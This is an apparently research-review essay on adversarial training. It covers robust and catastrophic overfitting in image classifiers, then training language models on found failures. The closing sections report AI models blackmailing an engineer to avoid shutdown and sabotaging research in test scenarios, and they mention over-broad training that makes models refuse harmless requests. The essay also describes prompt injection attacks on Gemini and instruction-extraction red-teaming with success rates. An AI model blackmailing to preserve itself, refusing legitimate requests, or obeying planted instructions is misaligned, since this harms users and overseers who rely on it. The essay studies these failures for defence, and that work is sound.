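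Liu and colleagues argue that successful remedies all avoid fitting hard pictures. Their examples include instance-wise adversarial training, which gives hard pictures a smaller perturbation budget, and self-adaptive training, which gives them targets that are easier to fit. They contrast these with geometry-aware reweighting, which gives hard pictures more weight and which other researchers later broke with stronger attacks. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yu and colleagues' loss scaling also fails against strong attacks, even though it gives more weight to pictures that the network already fits well. Reweighting the loss may cause the weakness regardless of which pictures gain weight.

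Liu and colleagues compared two ways of making training less demanding on hard pictures. Their baseline, a low-compute form of adversarial training, scored 44.48% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Giving hard pictures less weight raised the score to 46.15%. Mixing the labels with a running average of the network's predictions under attack raised it to 51.17%. Changing the targets thus helped much more than reducing the influence of hard pictures, as expected under the one-hot hypothesis.

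### Avoiding only the harmful pictures

Xu and colleagues tried to be more selective with a method called benign adversarial training. It reduces the influence of pictures like the plate that resembles an apple, but lets the network memorize other atypical pictures. If the network misclassifies the attacked version of an atypical picture and gives the wrong class a probability q, the picture's weight in the loss becomes:

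$$\exp(-\alpha q)$$

With α = 2, a confident mistake with q = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.17. Other pictures keep a weight of 1. A second term in the loss pulls together the network's internal representations of typical pictures in the same class and pushes those of different classes apart.

On CIFAR-100, they compared the method with the most robust epoch of ordinary PGD-AT, using a PGD attack:

| Method | Clean, all | Robust, all | Robust, typical | Robust, atypical |
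|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, most robust epoch | 56.9% | 27.4% | 59.0% | 7.7% |
| Benign adversarial training, α = 1 | 59.5% | 27.3% | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| Benign adversarial training, α = 2 | 59.3% | 27.4% | 60.3% | 7.4% |

The new method prevented the late drop, so the network could train to the end and gain two or three points of clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was no higher than with early stopping. On atypical pictures, robust accuracy stayed between 7% and 9%, so removing some harmful memorization did not teach the network robust features for rare kinds of pictures.

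Xu and colleagues suggest that the training set has too few examples of rare subpopulations to learn from. It may contain only one or two pictures of a rare subpopulation, so learning to classify that subpopulation robustly is like learning a whole task from one or two examples, and changing the loss does not add more pictures.

### Why robustness needs more examples

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues used artificial data to argue that robust training needs more examples than ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020). A small calculation shows how this can happen and why memorization is involved.

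Suppose each example consists of 3,000 numbers. In one class each number averages 0.1, and in the other −0.1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides this signal in any single number. An attacker can shift every number by 0.05, which is half the signal. A simple classifier reverses the signs of the examples in the second class, averages all its training examples, and uses the 3,000 averages as its weights. Its accuracy is then approximately:

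| Training examples | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 100% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Ten examples are enough for good clean accuracy because the errors in the 3,000 weights mostly cancel out on a new example. They don't cancel under attack, because the attacker shifts every number in the example in whichever direction makes a mistake more likely. With ten examples, the typical error in a weight is about 0.32, three times the correct value of 0.1, so most of what the attacker exploits is noise from the training examples.

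That noise helps the classifier on the training examples. Each example matches the trace it left in the weights, which gives it a margin too large for the attacker to overcome. The classifier is therefore robust on the training set but fragile on new examples. With more training examples, the noise averages out and only the signal remains, so this gap in robustness closes without any method to prevent memorization.

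Real pictures are much more complicated, and this classifier isn't trained against attacks. But the example suggests that extra data should raise the peak of robust test accuracy as well as prevent the late fall, and researchers can test this.

### Extra real pictures

Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, and it reached 52.01% robust accuracy against AutoAttack. They then trained it further on additional images. One pass through these images raised robust accuracy to 54.11%, and five passes raised it to 55.49%. Beyond five passes, robust accuracy began to fall, so the network could overfit the new images too.

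Giving hard images less weight and adding a TRADES-like penalty raised the results to 54.69% after one pass and 56.99% after five. The benefit grew from 0.6 to 1.5 points with repeated passes, as one would expect if repetition leads to memorization. On SVHN, however, the same changes added 1.7 points after a single pass, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that extra data and softer labels have partly the same effect. Difficulty-based smoothing added 1.1 points to TRADES when it trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but only about 0.6 to a method that also trains on unlabelled images.

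### Generated pictures

A diffusion model, which learns to produce new pictures resembling its training data, can supply many more examples. Such pictures nearly removed the late decline in Wang, Pang and colleagues' experiments. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) makes the stronger claim that generated pictures eliminate robust overfitting.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used a pool of 50 million generated pictures and varied their share of the training data. They trained a mid-sized transformer with TRADES for 1,000 epochs and measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack:

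| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

If an epoch here means 50,000 pictures, as is usual on CIFAR-10, the network trained only on real pictures saw each one 1,000 times. The network trained on 90% generated pictures saw each generated picture about once and each real one about 100 times, so it had far less opportunity to memorize. It was also 17 points more robust.

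The last row is the most informative because that network trained on no real pictures and was still almost as robust as the best network in the comparison. It couldn't memorize the CIFAR-10 training set directly, though some details of real pictures may have reached it through the generator.

Extra data prevents the late fall in robustness and also raises the peak considerably. Wu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 67.31% against AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10 trained with generated images, nearly 13 points above the best epoch of Wang, Pang and colleagues' run with the same architecture on real images alone. The run with generated images lasted six times as long, but longer training on real images alone would probably have made the network worse. The remedies that use no extra data mostly raise the peak by two or three points.

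Label smoothing also helps less with so much data. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a smoothing level of 0.1 raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 70.52% to 71.07%, and stronger smoothing didn't improve it further. This is consistent with the idea that there is less memorization to prevent when data is plentiful, though the transformer may just be less sensitive to its labels.

These experiments change variety and repetition together, so they don't show which one matters. Researchers could separate the two by keeping the length of training fixed and drawing the generated pictures from pools of different sizes. If they also recorded robust accuracy on the training pictures, they could see whether the robust generalization gap closes, as it does in the calculation above.

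### How much vulnerability remains

With enough generated data, longer training improves robustness. Wu and colleagues evaluated the final network from each run, without early stopping. Their mid-sized transformer scored 71.31% against AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. A larger one scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. They don't report the best epoch of each run, so robustness may have declined slightly late in training, but not nearly as much as it usually does when networks train only on real images.

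The largest transformer classified 95.76% of unaltered test pictures correctly, so an attack still made it misclassify about 21 of every 100. That is far fewer than the 36 for PGD-AT's ResNet-18, although the networks differ greatly in size and training. On CIFAR-100, the same approach reached 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% robust accuracy, a gap of 38 points.

The best results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, are similar. *VanillaBench* gives the leading entries as of July 2026:

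| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 93.60% | 75.28% | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7 |

A chart caption in the same paper gives 64% as the top of the CIFAR-10 range, but the text contradicts it. The newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

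Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The gap between the leading robust network and the best ordinary network is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points on ImageNet.

Memorizing individual training pictures is unlikely to explain most of the gap that remains in Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, because the networks trained on tens of millions of different pictures and kept improving with longer training. More likely, the networks still rely on features that hold for new pictures but fail under attack, or they haven't yet learned enough robust features.

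## Does adversarial training fix instances or a disposition?

When a network misclassifies an attacked picture of a cat, training can fix the instance by correcting the answer for that picture and slight variations of it. Training can also fix the disposition, the general tendency behind the mistake, so that the network withstands attacks on pictures of cats that were not in its training data. Adversarial training does some of both. The balance depends on which pictures and attacks count as unseen, so a claim that a network is robust means little unless it specifies both.

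### Dispositions as proportions

On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. A glass inside packing material is a standard counterexample, because it wouldn't break if struck but still seems fragile. Li and Li's stored-ball classifier resembles the packed glass, because stored labels protect the region around each training picture while the ordinary classifier underneath remains as fragile as before. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is only disposed to break when struck without its packing. On either view, striking the packed glass reveals little about how it would behave unpacked.

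Manley and Wasserman, two philosophers whose account the encyclopedia also covers, allow for degrees. On their account, an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. One object is more disposed to break than another if its proportion is larger. For a classifier f, this becomes:

$$\text{fragility}(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(a(x)) \neq y \ \text{ for some } a \in \mathcal{A}\big)$$

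Let 𝒟 be the distribution of images and 𝒜 the set of changes an attacker may make. If 𝒜 contains every change of up to 8/255 per pixel, fragility is the robust error on new images. Fixing instances lowers robust error only on the training images, while fixing the disposition lowers it across 𝒟.

According to the encyclopedia, proportions are hard to define when there are infinitely many cases. For pictures, researchers avoid this problem by using a test set as a sample. Nobody has a comparable sample of all possible kinds of attack, so an average over "unseen attacks" depends on which attacks the researchers included.

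A proportion also leaves out the cause. On David Lewis's analysis, a fragile object has an intrinsic property that would combine with a blow to break it. In a classifier, the corresponding property is probably its reliance on non-robust features. Errors under one attack can become rarer while this reliance stays the same or grows.

### Patches that leave the source in place

Writers on AI safety have worried about the same possibility in systems that pursue goals. The standard statement of the worry, an AI alignment reference page called *Nearest unblocked strategy*, uses the example of an AI that is told to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. If its designers add a penalty for heroin, the AI is likely to find another drug or trick with nearly the same effect. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour probably scored highly under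 the AI's reward, and the patch leaves that reward in place, so a similar behaviour may be just as attractive to the AI and just as dangerous.

The argument applies only when the system is searching for something that satisfies a criterion, the space of options is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours, and the designers lack an exact specification of what they want. *Nearest unblocked strategy* extends the argument to training on examples, since a set of labelled examples is unlikely to cover every dimension of such a space. It also describes a weak chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If that move is forbidden, the program might move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons.

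An image classifier meets these preconditions only in part. The attacker, not the network, searches for mistakes, and if training closes off one perturbation, the attacker can look for the nearest one that still works. But the permitted region has an exact mathematical definition, whereas nobody can define all the bad ways to make people happy. Adversarial training also generates new attacks against the current network at every update, which makes it much more thorough than patching a fixed list of attacks. This thoroughness applies to perturbations of the training pictures, and whether the effect carries over to other pictures and other attacks has to be tested.

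### Four tests

One can check how far a correction reaches with four tests:

- New perturbations: run the training attack again on the training pictures, from new starting points.
- New pictures: run the same attack on test pictures.
- Stronger attacks: search the same permitted region around the test pictures more thoroughly.
- Other changes: alter the test pictures in ways that the budget doesn't cover, for example by shifting their colours or warping them slightly.

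The table applies them to four classifiers. The percentages come from Dong and colleagues' TRADES networks, except for the 100%, which holds by construction.

| Classifier | New perturbations | New pictures | Stronger attacks | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | Fails | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails |
| Trained on random labels | 99.55% | 0.15% | Fails | Fails |
| Stored-ball classifier | 100% | Nearly as fragile as an undefended network | The same | The same |
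| Trained on true labels | 97.28% | 49.16% | Usually a little lower | Often much lower |

A network can resist new perturbations of its training pictures purely through memorization, as the random-label network shows. A stronger attack on those pictures wouldn't necessarily expose the problem, because the stored-ball classifier would withstand even an exhaustive search of the ball. Exposing it requires either a new picture or a change large enough to leave the ball, where the fragile classifier takes over.

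Memorization alone can't produce robust accuracy on new pictures well above the 10% that a constant answer would score, because a stored label covers only the region around one training picture. A few test pictures may be near-duplicates of training pictures, but they are unlikely to account for much of the 49% robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy on new pictures proves that a network generalizes, but the network may still store its training pictures. For example, a classifier could keep every training picture and give each new picture the label of the nearest one. Any success on new pictures would then come from the general rule that nearby pictures tend to share a label.

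Test pictures are new only to a degree, because they usually come from the same collection as the training pictures. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 robust networks on pictures from other collections and on pictures degraded by noise, blur or weather. Under attack, the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.7% on the standard test set to 44.4% on these other pictures. Without an attack, its accuracy fell less, from 93.2% to 76.0%. Much of its robustness therefore depended on the test pictures resembling the training pictures.

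### Resisting one attack and failing another

In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained with a single-step attack suddenly loses its accuracy against PGD, which shows how narrow a correction can be. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the failure in *Fast is better than free*. They wanted to train with a single-step attack because it needs far less computation than PGD. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results with a budget of 8/255, tested with a 50-step PGD attack restarted ten times.

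| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unaltered picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random starting point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random starting point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random starting point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps (PGD) | 82.46% | 50.69% |

If a pixel has the value 120, a full step from the unaltered picture always moves it to 112 or 128. A network can therefore resist the attack by classifying the image correctly at 112, 120 and 128, even if it is wrong at 116. Random starting points make the attack visit values in between. A step of 16/255 removes that benefit because it pushes every pixel to the edge of its permitted range, wherever it starts. Wong and colleagues concluded that the training attack has to cover the whole permitted region.

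Random starting points don't always prevent the collapse, though. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with random starting points on CIFAR-10. At its most robust epoch, the model had 34.31% accuracy under the single-step attack used in training and 26.01% under ten-step PGD. By the end of training, its accuracy had risen to 76.62% under the single-step attack and fallen to 0.00% under PGD.

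*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that accuracy against the single-step attack jumps on test pictures as well as on training pictures, so this isn't memorization of the training pictures. The correction generalizes across pictures but not across attacks. Wong and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD dropped to zero on the training set too. A network can therefore resist the same attack on new pictures and still be wrong somewhere in the permitted region around almost every picture, including those it trained on.

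In Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Pan repeated the training, saving the network every 100 updates, and found that accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two neighbouring saves while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Just before the collapse, the single-step attack and PGD altered pictures in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82 between them (1 would mean the same direction), but afterwards the cosine was 0.00. The single-step attack had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on clean pictures.

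Even a multi-step attack can miss a network's vulnerability if it is too weak. Measured with a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, one network's robust accuracy rose to 86%, though a ten-step attack could easily defeat it. Part of the reason may be that three such steps can't reach the edge of an 8/255 budget from the unaltered image.

Pan also found that the training loss barely reflects the collapse. An average of the network's weights over recent updates stayed robust throughout, so Pan moved gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, while the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. Since both sets of weights have nearly the same loss, minimizing the loss barely favors the robust one.

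Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them. The resets work because they use information that the training loss lacks, namely how the network performs on held-out images under a stronger attack. They failed with plain single-step training and worked only with a version that also keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together.

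Researchers have described what changes inside the network in several ways. Zhao and colleagues compare the single-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They think the perturbation comes to reveal the correct label instead of hiding it. They repaired the collapsed network by training it further on clean pictures, but the failure tended to come back. Wei and colleagues found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features that several classes share. They saw a milder form of this loss in robust overfitting.

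Robustness from multi-step adversarial training usually carries over to stronger attacks within the same perturbation budget. Four robust ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) were trained on attacks of only three PGD steps. Their accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under a 100-step PGD attack. The most robust network scored 63.9% under PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

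For small networks, an exact solver can prove whether any permitted change to a picture would fool the network. Wong and colleagues used one on two small networks trained on MNIST. The network trained with a single-step attack scored 97.53% under PGD at a budget of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The solver proved that no permitted change could fool it on 96.8% of the pictures, so its resistance to PGD was almost the same as its resistance to all permitted changes. At 0.3, the budget used in training, the calculation was too big to finish.

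Published results have often failed this test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for almost all the defences in a large comparison, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Many of those defences had partly fixed the network's response to one attack.

### Other kinds of perturbation

Adversarial training that makes a network robust to small pixel changes only partly makes it robust to other changes, such as slightly different colours or light fog. A person who recognizes a cat despite faint noise can also recognize it under these other changes, and a network with the same general ability should too.

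In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with per-pixel attacks, then tested them on six attacks not used in training, including artificial fog and snow, elastic warping and changes to JPEG encoding. For each attack, they divided the network's accuracy over six strengths by the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained against the attack.

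| Per-pixel budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score on per-pixel attacks | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against per-pixel attacks with a budget of 4/255 tripled the score on unseen attacks, so it changed more than the response to per-pixel attacks. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 added another 17 points to the score on per-pixel attacks but lowered the score on unseen attacks by 5. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of that loss, since between 8/255 and 32/255 clean accuracy fell by about a ninth while the score on unseen attacks fell by a quarter. At large budgets, the networks seem to specialize in the attack they train on. Training under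 an ℓ2 budget generalized better to unseen attacks, with a best score of 50.7.

The newer networks that Li and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with six unseen attacks show the same mixture. Two of the attacks were close to the training attack, one with a larger per-pixel budget and one with an ℓ2 budget. The other four shifted colours, moved parts of the picture slightly, or made any change that stayed small on a measure of perceived similarity. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD scored 49.4% on its training attack, 45.5% on the two similar attacks and 19.1% on the other four. A network trained to handle noise and blur but not attacks scored 0.0% on all six, despite a clean accuracy of 96.5%. The 19.1% is therefore real transfer, although some of the four attacks may be stronger than the training attack, which would explain part of the drop from 49.4%.

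Across all the networks, higher robustness to the training attack correlated with higher robustness to other budgets and to colour shifts. It was almost unrelated to robustness against spatial changes or one of the two attacks based on perceived similarity. The most robust network scored 70.7% on the training attack and averaged 35.8% on the six unseen ones. Li and colleagues extrapolated that a network with 100% robustness to the training attack would average only 52% on the others.

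That prediction assumes new methods will follow the old trend, and some existing ones don't. A method called HE scored 53.8% on the training attack and 46.2% on the unseen ones, more than the leading network. Extra training data also raised robustness to unseen attacks above the trend, and real images helped more than generated ones. Larger networks did worse than predicted because their gains were mostly on the training attack.

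One response is to train on more kinds of attack. In the same comparison, a network trained only on small spatial changes scored 0.1% on per-pixel attacks. A network trained on four kinds of attack scored 39.9% on per-pixel attacks and 25.0% on the four less similar ones, two of which it had trained on. This second network's architecture differs from the ResNet-18's, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but training on more kinds of attack seems to somewhat reduce robustness to each. *TaFD* (2026) describes resisting fine pixel changes and ignoring large changes of colour or shape as conflicting training goals.

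Variety within one kind of attack is more promising. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fine-tuned networks on pictures overlaid with coloured masks. Networks trained on a single colour scheme were easy to fool with other schemes. A network trained on two schemes and randomly chosen masks had an 18% advantage over the others on masks whose settings were all new. It apparently learned a more general correction when its training examples varied in the same ways as the later masks.

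Robust networks can also disagree with people on pictures that no attacker has altered. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that one robust network confidently put in one class and another put in a different one. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each network matched people's answers about 50% of the time on the pictures made to set it against another network. Because the two networks always disagreed, exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The average therefore had to be 50%, so it isn't damning in itself.

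A better comparison uses 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants' answers matched one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures look somewhat unnatural, and the procedure selected them for being difficult, but the result still suggests that training against small changes can keep a network's answer stable around ordinary pictures without putting the boundaries between classes where people put them.

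### What training error can prove

On one reading of these results, low error on attacked training pictures is no evidence that a disposition has changed. The training objective rewards a network only for the regions around its training pictures. A network can meet this objective by learning robust features or by storing labels, which is why Dong and colleagues' networks reached almost the same robust training accuracy with true labels as with random ones. The problem is worse in catastrophic overfitting, where the training loss can stay low even when those regions are full of errors.

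On another reading, a network acquires the disposition by degrees and memorizes where it has too little data. It memorizes only what the robust patterns in its examples don't explain, so more data should close the robust generalization gap.

The two readings are mostly compatible, since one concerns what training error can prove and the other concerns what training does. They lead to different expectations only if the first is taken to mean that adversarial training never does more than fit regions, which is false. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer only on generated pictures, yet it withstood PGD on nearly three quarters of the real test pictures. It seems very unlikely that most of those pictures lay within 8/255 of a generated one.

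A shortage of training data is a weaker explanation for failures against unseen kinds of attack. More images help, but a million more photographs with per-pixel perturbations would include no examples of warping, and nothing in the objective requires the network to give the same answer when an image is warped. Adversarial training mainly instils a disposition to resist small changes of roughly the kind used in training, with some benefit against other changes that exploit the same weaknesses.

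### Cases with no general rule

It may be unreasonable to expect a general correction for every failure, because some pictures may follow no general rule. If a training picture of a truck is labeled "frog", the network can only memorize it, and would do better not to. There is a rule for recognizing a rare kind of bird, but the network can't learn it from one example, which is why Feldman thinks a correctly labeled picture of such a bird is worth memorizing.

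This objection is right about how to interpret the failures. If a network withstands attacks on one unusual picture of a bird but fails on the next, that doesn't prove that training could have removed a general tendency and didn't, because there may have been too little data to remove it. But the network is just as vulnerable either way. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, memorizing rare pictures helped the network classify similar ones only when those weren't attacked.

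Some hard pictures still follow a rule. Ordinary networks trained only on the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures learned a good deal that applied to new ones, and people can still recognize most pictures after an attack.

A developer who finds a failure can check whether it follows a general rule by collecting many variants of it, training on some and testing on the rest. If the network improves on the held-out variants, there was a rule and the network learned at least part of it. If it improves only on the variants it trained on, there may be no rule, or too few examples to learn it. Repeating the experiment with more variants would help to tell these apart, since extra examples improve results on held-out variants only if there is a rule to learn.

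## Does training language models on found failures fix more than those failures?

Developers also train language models on failures they have found. For example, a tester might discover that a model obeys a malicious instruction hidden in an email, and the developer then trains the model on better responses to similar cases. This training often corrects the model's behavior well beyond those cases, though determined attackers can usually still make it fail.

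Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on how much each pixel in an image may change. Nobody can list every rewording that keeps a request's meaning, and changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous. Researchers therefore apply the four image-classifier tests to language models by holding out whole kinds of cases from training, such as an attack method, a software tool or a type of task. They have to judge how different the held-out kind must be from the training cases.

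### Attacks renewed against the corrected model

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. The developers generated thousands of planted instructions that made a model try to leak private data. They paired these with responses that carried out only the user's request, and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The training data included attacks that misused an email tool but none that misused a calendar tool.

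The developers first tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The developers then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows how often the attacks extracted a passport number:

| Tool misused | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
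|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate of the three methods fell by 47 points for both tools, so on average the correction carried over fully to the held-out tool. But the success rate of TAP, which writes its attacks in ordinary language, fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for calendar. With just two tools, it is hard to know whether training on one of them caused that difference.

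The developers also used all three methods to help generate the training data, so the table has no results for unseen attack methods. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. The developers think Gemini 2.5's greater capability made attacks in ordinary language harder to stop.

As with image classifiers, the contrast between 18% and 94.6% shows that a model can resist old attacks and still fail against new ones. A simple written warning placed after the untrusted text worked much better against TAP on the calendar tool, reducing the attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Apparently, the models could already distinguish planted instructions from real ones but didn't do so reliably without a reminder.

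In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to Mądry and colleagues' min-max training, generating new attacks against the current model throughout. They trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-priority instructions when a lower-priority message contradicts them. For example, a developer might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, and a user might try to extract it. An attacking model wrote a message and revised it based on whether it worked, within a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then received a reward if a short program confirmed that its response obeyed the developer.

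The training tasks were simple, but the improvement extended to more complicated ones. The share of correct responses rose from 84% to 95% in a set of conversations where users contradicted system instructions, but stayed at 86% where system and developer instructions conflicted. On a fixed set of prompt injections against agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), the share rose from 44% to 100%.

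That 100% may overstate the model's robustness, as the 18% did for Gemini. Guo and colleagues ran a harder test with 127 people, who could keep revising their attacks and earned a bounty for success. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model. The test used new attackers but the same types of task as in training. The researchers also trained another model specifically to attack the retrained one, and the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

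Training on found failures can generalize too widely, making a language model refuse harmless requests as well as attacks. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues also trained on harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without these requests, the average robustness score rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) came closer to repeating the image experiments. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into spam detectors, then trained them against an attack that adds ten tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a message. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the tokens slightly earlier, while smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning, although the researchers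 ran that test only once per model. Even the largest models learned a defence that depended partly on where the attack appeared.

Training sometimes needs no examples of attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. Trained only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% when its training also included two families of disguised requests. The model probably already recognized most of the disguised requests as harmful, so the defence only had to make it refuse them.

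### Examples of good conduct and the reasons behind it

Prompt injections involve an outside attacker, but a model can also do harm while pursuing its assigned goal. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested models in fictional scenarios with no ethical way to reach a goal, and the models often chose a harmful way. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model took the harmful option in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. For training, they generated other scenarios with a similar structure and kept transcripts in which the assistant behaved well.

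| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues got the ethical reasoning by telling the model to think carefully about rules, honesty and human oversight while it generated the responses. They removed those instructions before training. The assistant refused to do harm in both sets of transcripts, so examples of refusal alone had little effect, even on closely related tests.

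The advice data differed much more from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, whereas in the tests the assistant had to act. Before training, Claude rewrote each response to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Advice alone wasn't enough without this step. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped it, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

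Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve results on a broader automated audit of other kinds of misbehaviour, but training on the advice data did. The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never chose blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the audit is better evidence that training on the scenarios fixed the tested behaviour but not its underlying cause.

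Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent with tools. But the advice data nearly eliminated the failure and also consisted of chats, so the chat format can't have been the main obstacle. The content of the responses seems to have mattered more. Format still had some effect, because adding descriptions of tools the model never needed made harmful choices fall slightly faster during training.

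In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show why examples alone may not determine what a model learns. They trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

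They used the same method on scenarios like Anthropic's. They first trained the models on documents explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and then on simple chats that followed the same principles. Harmful choices fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on chats with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With far more chats, training without the documents also brought the rate close to zero in Qwen3-32B. The documents covered the motives that the tests were designed to provoke, so only the setting was new to the models.

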